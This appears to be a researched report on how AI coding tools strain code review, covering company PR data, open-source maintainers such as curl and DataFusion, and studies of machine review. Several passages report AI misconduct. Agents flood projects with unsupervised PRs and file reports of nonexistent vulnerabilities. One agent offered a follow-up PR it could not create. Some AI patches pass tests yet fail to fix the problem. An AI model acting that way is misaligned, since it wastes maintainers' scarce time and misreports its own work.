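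The company handled the load mainly by changing how it reviewed PRs. The share of PRs that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with a machine review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39% of PRs to about 21%. Silent approvals, which have no comment, stayed at about half of PRs.

The number of reviews can rise even as the share of PRs reviewed falls, if the total number of PRs grows fast enough. The table therefore converts the shares into counts, starting from 100 PRs in early 2025. The counts and growth figures are calculated from the study's rounded numbers.

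| Human review received | Before | After | Growth | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive review | 39 | 65 | 1.7x | 1.1x |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 2.9x | 1.9x |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9.0x | not applicable |
| **All PRs** | **100** | **310** | **3.1x** | **2.1x** |

People commented on about two-thirds more PRs than before, but the number of reviewers also grew by half, so substantive reviews per reviewer rose only about 10%. This is consistent with the study's own count for the median reviewer, which stayed at about three reviews with comments a month, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. However, the estimated 10% rise depends on the share of PRs assumed to have received substantive review at the start. Among merged PRs, that share peaked at about 48% before the mandate, and measured from that peak, substantive reviews per reviewer would have fallen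 by about 10%.

Each reviewer could apparently do a fairly fixed amount of careful reviewing, much like the 80 reviewer hours in the earlier capacity model. But comments are an imperfect sign of care, because someone may read a change closely and have nothing to add, especially if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the faults.

### Longer waits for the changes people reviewed

The 20% delay mentioned earlier between the first human review and the merge comes from comparing PRs that the company labeled as AI-written with other PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month after the mandate. The labeled PRs also waited about 15% longer for their first human review.

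The labeled PRs got about 9% more comments from people but went through no more rounds of revision. The researchers take this to mean that reviewers engaged more with the code, not that authors had more to fix. This fits the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, in which people looked longer at code they believed AI had written. But the 20% is elapsed time, not reading time. AI-written PRs may also have been harder in ways their size doesn't capture.

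The company's overall merge delays fell in early 2026 because a larger share of PRs skipped substantive human review, not because reviewers had caught up. The time within which 90% of merged PRs went from first commit to merge had peaked at about 66 hours in 2025. For PRs with a substantive human review, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before AI use took off.

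### Reverts and follow-up fixes

The study found no sign that the company had let in many more bad changes, which developers would likely have had to undo or repair. Reverts, which are PRs that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all PRs than before. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times by April 2026, while PRs per developer rose 1.8 times in the same statistical model.

The researchers also checked whether authors had to return to their AI-written code. Within a week of merging a labeled PR, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other PRs. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Authors who had just merged AI-written code were busier in general, and the researchers found no significant extra tendency to fix bugs.

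These measures would miss a defect that a colleague repairs, or one that the author repairs a month later. The researchers had no records of outages or reported bugs, and they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier PR. If the number of PRs grows faster than people discover faults, the share of PRs that get reverted falls even when the code gets no better. A team with a coding agent may also find it easier to repair a bad change with another PR than to revert it.

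Bug-fix PRs per developer rose 2.6-fold, more than any other type. The researchers couldn't tell whether these PRs fixed old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. The flat rates are therefore good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that skipping review did no harm.

### Other companies

At other companies, the delay may have been larger and review may have changed less. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of more than 700 software companies. After companies introduced coding agents, the number of PRs rose by 23% and the average time from submission to merge rose by 49%. The share of PRs in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled.

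The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. If the workforce stayed the same size, each reviewer had about 8% more PRs to review. That seems too small an increase to explain a 49% longer wait, unless reviewers were already close to capacity, as in the earlier queue model. Larger or harder PRs could also explain the longer wait.

Comments per PR rose by 35%, but by March 2026 AI agents were writing 23.3% of all comments. If both figures described the same PRs, and AI had written no comments before the rise, people would be writing only about 4% more comments per PR, so much of the apparent increase in scrutiny could have come from AI.

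The companies completed tasks and major features at about the same rate as before. Slower review doesn't fully explain this. If every change takes three days longer to merge, the monthly total drops at first but then recovers. It stays lower only if the backlog keeps growing or people abandon PRs. Otherwise, the extra PRs may have added code without completing more planned work.

A study at Microsoft provides better evidence that output can grow without reviewers falling behind, at least for a while. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 of the company's software engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of heavy Copilot use with the same engineer's weeks without it. Engineers completed 40.5% more PRs in the heavy weeks for similar amounts of time in coding tools and web browsers. The increase was largest,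 at about 70%, for PRs that touched seven or more files, so splitting work into smaller pieces is unlikely to explain the increase here too.

Engineers both wrote more and reviewed more PRs in the heavy weeks, so the extra writing did not come from doing fewer reviews. Since the comparison holds coding and browser time fixed, they may have spent less time on each review or less time on other things. Heilman and colleagues counted reviews but did not measure how long they took or how careful they were, so an approval without comments may count as much as an hour of reading.

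The comparison also can't show whether a team's reviewers could handle a 40% increase in PRs from everyone at once, because one engineer's extra PRs in a busy week add little to the team's review queue. An engineer's heavy use of Copilot was associated with only 1% to 2% more PRs from teammates, which suggests that busy periods for whole teams don't explain the 40.5%.

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, surveys people across the industry about software delivery. Its 2025 report drew on nearly 5,000 responses (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). The association between AI use and the amount of software delivered turned from negative in 2024 to positive in 2025 (RedMonk, 2025), but AI use was still associated with more instability, which covers releases that fail or need rework.

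Weaker review could explain why output rose while stability fell, but so could worse code or poor testing. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, draws on interviews and similar evidence from software engineers. It reports that when AI saves people time on writing, they often spend that time checking the result. A survey can show that engineers notice this, but not how much checking each change gets.

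In 2026 DORA published another report, on the return from investing in AI. It warns that organizations often become less productive at first, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). The report attributes the dip to the time needed to learn the tools, the extra work of verifying AI-written code, and bottlenecks in testing and change approval. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) puts the dip in the first one to three months. At the company with the mandate, by contrast, developers' output rose on average as soon as they adopted AI, but the study reports no comparable recovery in substantive review.

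### Where the 91% figure comes from

Articles about AI and code review often repeat the claim, from a 2025 report by the vendor Faros, that review time has increased by 91%. Code Board's *The Review Bottleneck*, for example, cites it along with the report's claims that developers using AI complete 21% more tasks and merge 98% more PRs.

Two blog articles have credited Faros's results to DORA. tianpan.co's *DORA Metrics in 2026* attributes the 21% and 98% to "recent DORA research". Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* attributes both figures, and a 441% increase in review time from Faros's 2026 report, to DORA's 2025 report. Readers could easily mistake these articles for independent confirmation from a large survey, but they repeat one vendor's data.

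According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company got the 91% from activity records of more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Most teams' AI use grew over time, so the high-use quarters usually came later, and other changes in the meantime could have affected review. The 91% is therefore a correlation, not an estimate of what AI caused.

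Faros published only statistically significant correlations, based on data from at least six companies. This rule removes weak results, but it also makes the published ones look more consistent than the whole set. Faros's explanation doesn't define "review time", which could mean the time a pull request waits, the time until someone approves it, or something else.

Faros's other results also make the 91% figure harder to interpret. Its *Lab vs. Reality* reports no correlation between AI use and how long tasks or PRs took from start to finish. If review time nearly doubled while the total didn't change, then either other stages got faster, review was a small part of the total, or the two measures covered different work. Faros also found no significant correlation between AI use and results for whole companies. At most, the 91% figure shows that review took longer in teams during periods of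 heavier AI use.

LinearB's data are consistent with this, but LinearB sells tools for automating review. Pearson's *Code generation is faster than ever, but shipping value isn't* reports that agents' PRs wait 5.3 times as long before a reviewer picks them up. ETN adds that even the best-performing organizations merged 79% of agents' PRs within 30 days, compared with 92% of human ones. In the weaker organizations, the figure for agents was 37%. Reviewers may have been too busy for these PRs, or nobody may have wanted them.

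### Slower review or less review

At the company with the mandate, most of the growth in PRs bypassed careful human review. For every 100 PRs in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Silent approvals and PRs that no person reviewed accounted for 184 of the 210 extra PRs, or 88%.

If the company had kept the substantive share at 39% and its reviewers had commented on no more PRs than they actually did, total volume could have risen to only about 1.7 times its old level. With 1.5 times as many developers, output per developer would have been about 1.1 times the old level, far below the target. The true limit was probably higher, because reviewers could probably have commented on more PRs if they had written less code themselves. Still, the company is unlikely to have doubled output per developer with its old level of review.

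Some of the skipped reviews may not have been worth doing. Late in the period, the company began sending some PRs through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which PRs can go without human review, setting targets for how much review the rest get, and tracking code that people no longer read. A company that counts only merged PRs will see the doubling but miss the fall in substantive review.

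Reviews also seem to have been both delayed and skipped at other companies. *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?* reports 2026 data from the vendor Faros on 22,000 developers. With heavier AI use, the median time to a first review rose by 156.6%, and 31.3% more PRs merged without any review. If the 31.3% refers to the number of PRs, the share without review may have fallen, because developers were also merging more PRs in total. The figures for the company with the mandate are firmer because they give shares as well as volume. Review there slowed the changes that people still examined, but total output still grew because the company let most of the extra PRs merge without a person's comments.

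## What happened to open-source maintainers

At the company with the mandate, the number of reviewers grew as fast as the number of authors. The employer paid both, so it had a financial reason to prevent careless pull requests (PRs). An open-source project has no such protection, because almost anyone can send its few maintainers a PR without spending any time on the review.

Reviewing a stranger's work also carries more risk of wasted effort than reviewing a colleague's. Team members know each other and can build a common understanding of the code over many reviews. With one-time contributors, ezyang (2026) points out in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, maintainers don't know whether a long-term relationship is worth the effort. Some projects have responded by refusing all outside contributions.

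### Five hundred open pull requests

Apache DataFusion, the database query engine that Lamb helps maintain, had about 300 open PRs in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb reports that the number of accounts opening their first DataFusion PR each month more than tripled between June and October. Several accounts sent PRs to more than 20 projects within 30 days, and some submitted over 500 PRs. The account that opened 12 DataFusion PRs in under three hours averaged less than 15 minutes per PR. Reviewing all 12 would take a maintainer about five to ten hours at the 24 to 48 minutes per change estimated for Google.

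The computers that test each PR fell behind too. DataFusion belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, which used to have practically unlimited capacity on GitHub's testing service, so tests started within a minute or two. On some days in the fall, they took more than seven hours to start, so even a regular contributor with a one-line fix could lose a working day waiting.

The maintainers made four changes:

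- Contributors without write access may have only three PRs open at a time, not counting drafts.
- The project asks AI agents to open PRs only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close unsupervised ones sooner.
- A script identifies unusually prolific authors. Maintainers close these authors' PRs if review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited AI output.
- Tests run in each contributor's own copy of the project and use that contributor's computing allowance.

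The tests took minutes again after the project moved them to run on contributors' computing time. But the number of open PRs was still climbing when Lamb wrote on December 1, and he doesn't expect that to change. PRs still need review by someone who understands DataFusion, and the project can't make contributors supply that.

The limit of three restricts how many PRs an account has open, not how many it submits. If maintainers reject each PR within a day, one agent can still submit about 90 a month, and 167 accounts with three PRs each can keep 500 open. According to Apache DataFusion's *Contributor guide*, the number of open PRs now far exceeds the project's review capacity, and the limit is meant to let reviewers focus on fewer of them. Lamb values the limit because contributors now have to decide which changes matter most and explain why, which helps him decide where to spend his time.

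The count of open PRs includes ones that nobody intends to read, so it doesn't show how hard the maintainers are working. Lamb, for example, has taken on the extra work of reviewing PRs that other maintainers have approved, and he often asks for changes before the merge.

### False reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, had a different problem. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, which leads many people to look for security flaws in it. When someone reports that an attacker could exploit a flaw in the code, a person who knows the code has to check whether that is true.

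Pull requests gave curl much less trouble than security reports. In January 2026, Stenberg said the project spent no human time on a pull request until it had passed about 200 automated checks. Those checks can't test a security report, because it is an argument in prose.

In April 2019, the curl project began paying rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities. The program uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Many of the rest were "AI slop" (careless AI output), and some described flaws that did not exist.

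In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), Stenberg wrote that each report engaged three or four of the seven members of curl's security team, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for up to three hours. Some of his colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up all of that time. An assessment could last from hours to several days (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*).

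When three or four people each spend 30 minutes on a report, it takes 1.5 to 2 hours in total. By the earlier formula for labor per approved decision, each confirmed vulnerability takes 10 to 13 hours when 15% of reports are genuine, and 30 to 40 hours when 5% are. The true figure was probably higher, since some reports took much longer than 30 minutes.

The curl team tried less drastic remedies first. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and open source, a form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Reporters whom the team banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Stenberg also considered charging a fee for each report but decided it would be complicated to run and would deter some people with genuine findings. The project stopped paying rewards on January 31, 2026.

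Stenberg suspected that paying rewards was a big part of the problem. But he also published a comparison with other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, where the number of reports had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Rewards alone therefore can't explain why curl fared so much worse.

### Good reports that took more time

In April 2026, Stenberg said that curl had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good ones, almost all written with AI (Help Net Security, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the share of reports that identified genuine vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

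This is more likely the result of better AI models than of ending the rewards. The volume went up after the payments stopped, and in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend.

The team had more work even though the confirmation rate rose. For every 100 reports in 2025, it confirmed fewer than five vulnerabilities and rejected the rest. At twice the volume and the higher rate, it would confirm about 31 of 200 reports and reject about 169. If each report takes as long to review as before, the labor per confirmed vulnerability falls by two-thirds, but the total labor doubles.

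Each report also took longer. The team can close a false report once someone has shown that it is wrong. For a genuine one, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *The pressure*, he has to assess the flaw's severity, write a patch, find when the bug entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss it all with the reporter and the team. By May, more than one report was arriving each day, and they took up almost all his time. If 40 of his usual 50 hours a week went to seven or eight reports, he alone spent at least five hours on each, ten times the half hour per person he had suggested a year earlier.

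Reports also came in bursts. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Daniel's week* that eighteen arrived within 24 hours on a public holiday in May. Two years earlier, the team had received that many in two months. For the first time, his wife voiced concern about his working hours.

Part of the burden is the length of AI-written reports, which now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, even when the bug is simple. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain the issue briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations. This takes the reporter a few minutes and saves time for everyone who has to read the report.

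An accurate report may also describe something unimportant. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch from a free Anthropic scanning service that the project had chosen to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them were real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. He adds that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix, and eleven of the bugs were still open when he wrote.

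Opponents of AI often tell Stenberg to ignore such reports. He replies that a vulnerability puts users at risk no matter who or what found it. An Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had already found one of the worst flaws in curl in years. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the maintainers had brought a release forward to October 14 to fix this flaw and 21 less serious ones.

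The curl maintainers took one real break, in July 2026, when they accepted no vulnerability reports for the whole month. They felt relief within days. They reviewed PRs that had been waiting and returned to parts of the code they had neglected, so even the good reports had evidently been taking time from other work. Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from it, but he would be surprised if they had.

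Since October 26, curl has asked people to report vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public. These account for more than 90% of submissions. Stenberg admits that public reporting doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets outsiders help assess claims, write fixes and check advisories. It also gives attackers a little more time to exploit a known flaw, a risk the team accepts only for these less severe flaws. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

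### The Linux kernel's security list

Reports rose even more steeply for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. In *Significant raise of reports*, longtime maintainer Willy Tarreau, who posts on LWN as wtarreau (2026), estimated how many the kernel's private security list had received. The table sets his figures beside Stenberg's, converted to reports per week.

| Period | curl | Linux kernel |
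|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 | 2 to 3 |
| 2025 | 2 to 4 | about 10 |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | 35 to 70 |

The kernel's bug reports also improved. Tarreau blamed the 2025 increase in reports entirely on AI slop, but by March 2026 most reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. For the first time, the team also began to receive duplicates every day, because different people using similar tools were finding the same bugs. Even when a duplicate is correct and adds no new information, a maintainer has to read it to find that out.

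In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list almost entirely unmanageable. He argued that a bug found with AI isn't secret, since other people have probably found it too. Tom's Hardware reports that, under the kernel's documentation, reporters should treat such bugs as public and send them directly to the maintainers of the affected code, with a tested way to reproduce the problem. This spreads the work, as curl later tried to do. Torvalds also asked people to write a patch, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. That saves work only if the patch is good, and most patches in curl's November batch still needed a person's help.

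The number of vulnerabilities the kernel's maintainers fixed per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). A project can evidently review more when it has people to recruit, but curl's security team had seven members, most of whom had other jobs.

### How common the problem is

DataFusion, curl and the kernel are well known and attract unusual attention. In October 2026, the Linux Foundation published a survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about one in four PRs was low-quality or AI-generated, Help Net Security reports. For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three. Respondents from those projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and worried most about burnout, while those from smaller projects worried most about code quality.

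The one-in-four figure is a collective impression, and nobody counted PRs to check it. It also combines AI-written PRs with low-quality ones, though an AI-written PR may be excellent. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* describes the same quarter as low-quality "AI slop". The figure is better evidence that maintainers feel overloaded than of how many PRs are bad.

About six in ten contributors said they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. This could be consistent with the large number of poor PRs if a few people submit most of them. If 60 careful contributors each open one PR and one careless account opens 20, that account has opened a quarter of the PRs. DataFusion's prolific authors fit this pattern, and people like them may be less likely to answer a survey.

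Respondents who used AI said that it cut the time they spent writing code by 52% and reviewing it by more than 40%. If these estimates are right, reviewers would still fall behind, because a contributor could write about 2.1 times as much code in the same hours, while a reviewer could review only about 1.7 times as much. New contributors would widen the gap, and 71% of maintainers agreed that AI made it easier to start contributing. About one in five respondents said that AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

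In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues found that only about 16% of the agent-written PRs they studied had a recorded human review. But in a set of projects with PRs from both agents and people, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' PRs and 31% of the human-written ones. The low overall rate therefore seems to depend largely on which projects use agents, rather than on whether an agent wrote the PR.

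The reviews differed more in content. In projects with both agent-written and human-written PRs, about a quarter of people's comments on the agent-written PRs were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Not counting these instructions, or commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written PRs and 74 per 100 human-written ones. These counts still include remarks as short as "thanks".

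The figures cover only recorded reviews and don't separate strangers' PRs from those that a project's own developers had an agent write, so they don't measure how maintainers treat outsiders. When people do review AI-generated code, they seem to go through more rounds of discussion. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds than for human-written code.

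### Limits, bans and closed projects

In February 2026, GitHub began letting maintainers accept PRs only from collaborators or turn them off. In June it added a cap on open PRs from users without write access, like the one DataFusion uses. According to GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), maintainers choose the number and can exempt people they trust. PRs that an AI agent opens count toward its user's limit.

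GitHub sells its own coding agent, so it has a stake in how this turns out. Its *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers who like the cap, including one from AutoGPT who says it has made the team want to review PRs again. But GitHub chose the quotes and gives no figures on how the cap has affected queues. It concedes that a limit in one project doesn't stop an account from opening PRs in hundreds of others, and says it is exploring ways to detect such accounts. It is also developing a similar limit for issues, the posts in which people report bugs.

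Maintainers have little basis for choosing how many open pull requests (PRs) to allow from each user without write access. The developers of MapServer, software for publishing maps on the web, discussed a limit of three in July 2026, and one supporter wrote "your guess is as good as mine". In the same thread, *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, Rouault (2026) wanted to close three PRs from an account whose profile described it as an AI agent. A limit of three would have allowed all of them, so the maintainers needed their policy on AI tools to reject them.

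Other projects have gone further, as Danjou describes in *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests*. Ghostty, a terminal program, permanently bans people who submit bad AI-generated code and puts their names on a public list that other projects can use. A shared list can shut a careless contributor out of many projects instead of one, but that person can still open a new account, as reporters did to get around curl's bans.

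Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, closed the project to outside pull requests. If the code is the easy part, he asked, "why would I want someone else to write it?" His question makes sense for a feature he could describe to an agent himself, but less so for a bug that only an outsider has noticed. Even then, the outsider could report the bug without writing any code.

Closing pull requests wouldn't have spared Stenberg the work, because it came from reports of real flaws. A project can refuse code it never asked for, but refusing a correct vulnerability report leaves its users exposed to the flaw.

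## Whether machine review reduces the work left for people

A project that can't refuse submissions can still try to judge each one faster, for example by having an AI system review the code before or alongside a person. This may reduce people's work by shortening each human review or replacing some of them, but it may also add work by attracting more submissions, because contributors get feedback within minutes.

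The total time people spend reviewing is the number of pull requests (PRs), times the share that a person reviews, times the average length of a human review. That average includes the time people spend reading the machine's review. Suppose that 100 PRs a week each get a 30-minute human review, for a total of 50 hours. If machine review cuts the average to 24 minutes and lets people skip one PR in ten, the total falls to 36 hours. If the number of PRs then rises to 140, the total returns to about 50 hours, and the reviewers are as busy as before even though each review is faster.

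### Faster reviews and more difficulty keeping up

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at a large multinational software company. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of its four authors work at Microsoft and the fourth did the research as an intern there. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of whom had heavy review loads, then surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code. They got 2,590 responses, from about 9% of the people they emailed.

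Of the respondents, 82% had used AI review, and four in five of those used it at least half the time. Among users who rated its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Yet 56% of respondents said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier.

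The researchers compared this difficulty with four measures: whether developers had used AI for review, how often they used it, whether they had seen AI-written comments on the PRs they reviewed, and how often they saw them. None of the four was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Developers who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try it. Suppose that 50 busy reviewers rate their difficulty at 8 out of 10 and 50 others rate theirs at 4, and that using the tool lowers a reviewer's rating by one point. If 45 of the busy reviewers adopt it but only 25 of the others do, the users average 5.6 and the non-users 4.7, even though the tool helped everyone who used it. One interviewee, for example, wrote a review agent after PRs began arriving so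 fast that reviewing them could have filled eight hours a day.

The survey also had few people to use as a comparison group, because 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on PRs they reviewed. Even developers who never used AI for review themselves may have benefited from it. The results therefore show that widespread AI review hadn't solved the volume problem at this company, but not how much worse the problem would have been without it.

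No one timed the reviews either. People may misjudge their own reviewing, as many seem to have done in the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, so the 78% and 68% may be too favorable.

Other answers suggest that some of the saved time goes to checking AI comments. Reviewers most often used AI to understand a PR (79%), and interviewees did so more when the change was large or the code unfamiliar. But 89% of respondents who answered about other AI-written comments said they had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Respondents also reported problems that arose at least half the time: 54% found that AI comments missed important issues, 53% found them too long or complicated, and 28% found them difficult or slow to verify. Among AI users, 23% had let the AI post its comments automatically, which leaves the checking to whoever reads them.

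### The strategies reviewers ranked highest

Newman and colleagues also asked which changes in working practice had helped most. Respondents chose up to two that they had used or seen used. The table shows the five most popular choices and one less common practice.

| Strategy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own PR, by hand or with AI, before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
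| Authors explain the purpose of the PR and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down what people know about the code but never recorded | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| A PR must be ready, with a passing build, before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% |

The last column is biased toward common strategies because people could choose only those they had encountered. About two-thirds of the people who had encountered self-review put it in their top two, compared with about five in six for training sessions, which far fewer people had encountered.

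Three of the five most popular strategies require more of PR authors, as Danjou recommends. In a separate question about AI tools, the top choice was also to have the author or an AI system review the PR before anyone else does. This may save reviewers time even if the AI is no more accurate than before, because the author sorts the good comments from the bad. One engineering manager asks his team to run a review agent before opening a PR, then asks the AI the same question about the submitted PR to check whether they did.

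Newman and colleagues warn that a strategy people call helpful may not work. They also doubt that self-review alone will free reviewers to concentrate on design, because authors and reviewers look at a change differently.

### More pull requests after adopting Copilot's reviewer

GitHub's records might show whether machine review attracts submissions, which a survey of reviewers can't easily do. GitHub released its AI tool, Copilot Reviewer, to the public on February 26, 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) treats the release as a natural experiment, meaning an event outside the participants' control that changes conditions for some of them. The researchers followed 2,591 maintainers of Python projects from March 2024 to February 2026, using about 975,000 pull requests. Copilot reviewed pull requests for 689 of these maintainers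 at some point. The researchers compared the change in each adopter's monthly figures with the change among maintainers who had not yet adopted the tool.

After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests a month, with about 14% more review comments on each, or about 26% more comments in total. The paper's definition does not make clear whether the count includes Copilot's own comments. If it does, maintainers had more to read but may not have written more themselves.

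The 10% is approximate because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, to keep months without PRs in the data. The estimate therefore applies to the count plus one. It means about 2.2 more PRs a month, or 11%, for a maintainer with 20, and 0.2 more, or 21%, for a maintainer with one. Many maintainers in the data were closer to one PR a month than to 20.

PRs from human accounts jumped in the first month after adoption, soon returned to their earlier level, and eventually fell below the comparison group's. PRs from bot accounts kept rising. Xu and colleagues conclude that contributors welcomed the AI reviewer and then lost interest. But maintainers or their projects chose when to start using the tool once GitHub had made it available, and some may have started because they expected a busy month. Copilot use can also be recorded only in a month when the maintainer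 has a PR to review, so the recorded adoption dates will tend to fall in active months even if the tool attracts nobody. The researchers left out each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed PR, which removes only part of this problem.

Splitting work into smaller pieces could also explain some of the increase. After adoption, there were about 8% more PRs from human accounts, but each added about 14% fewer lines. At face value, reviewers would have had about 7% less new code to read in total, spread over more PRs.

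The rise in bot PRs is weak evidence about coding agents, because only 13 of the 119 bot accounts in the data belonged to AI agents, and those 13 accounted for 1.7% of PRs. The other bots follow fixed rules, for example to update outside libraries. A project that turns on an AI reviewer may turn on other automation at the same time, and the researchers concede that they can't easily separate the two.

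The results on speed have a different weakness. The paper compares human and bot PRs that Copilot reviewed with all the PRs it didn't review, from people and bots together. Compared with that mixed group, an open PR that Copilot had reviewed was about 4% more likely to be merged at any given moment if it came from a person, and about 21% less likely if it came from a bot. If bot PRs generally merge more slowly, this comparison would make them look slow and human PRs look fast even if Copilot had no effect. Testing whether Copilot slows bot PRs down would require comparing them with bot PRs it didn't review. Like other merge times, these figures also don't measure how long anyone spent reading.

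One of the paper's checks also appears to contain an error. It uses the share of a maintainer's PRs that Copilot reviewed, instead of a yes-or-no measure, and estimates an effect of 0.216 on human PRs with a standard error of 0.234. The table marks this estimate as significant at the 1% level, but an estimate smaller than its standard error is not statistically significant. The main estimates don't have this problem. They are reasonable evidence that maintainers had more work after adopting Copilot's reviewer, but much weaker evidence that the reviewer caused the increase.

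### How many machine comments lead to a change

Machine review can shorten human review only if people find enough of its comments worth acting on. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 GitHub projects, from 2022 to November 2025. AI agents started 56% of these conversations, and about 86% of the ones they started got no reply.

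Projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that agents suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. Agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so each group produced roughly 14,500 adopted changes. But projects had to sort through about six agent suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two from people.

The adoption rate also understates how often the agents were right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted agent suggestions that someone had answered. Of these, 28.7% were wrong, but in 24.0% of cases the author fixed the problem in another way. In a further 11.2%, someone said the problem was fixed but the researchers found no matching change. Most agent comments got no reply, so we don't know whether those were wrong, unimportant or unread.

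The same study found that conversations run 11.8% longer when people review AI-written code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so that is about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count includes replies from the agent that wrote the code, so people may not have written more. Some of these replies clearly wasted people's time. In one conversation, an agent offered to make a follow-up PR, and when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create PRs.

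These figures cover only AI accounts that identify themselves, so AI-written comments pasted from a personal account count as human. The data also end before today's models were released. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on 2,269 review tasks and found that they did worse as the number of review rounds grew, so longer discussions may remain a weak point.

### Whether people can skip what machines have checked

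A machine's approval can replace a human review only if it is reliable enough that nobody needs to look again. Many projects already act as if machine approval were that reliable. Among the agent-written PRs with a recorded review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. But agents may not have replaced people on all 7,625, because many might have had no review otherwise, and someone may have read others without leaving a comment. At the company with the mandate, where machine review overtook human review, the share of PRs with a human review did fall.

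Automated tests are the easiest check to run, and METR (2026) measured how far maintainers could rely on them. The four maintainers in its study didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. As a baseline, they also judged 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68%. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. The rejected patches had poor code quality, broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

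The tests rejected valid fixes less often than they passed patches that maintainers would not merge. The maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. In these projects, maintainers could reasonably have sent back patches that failed the tests without reviewing them, but they would still have needed to review patches that passed before merging them. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems.

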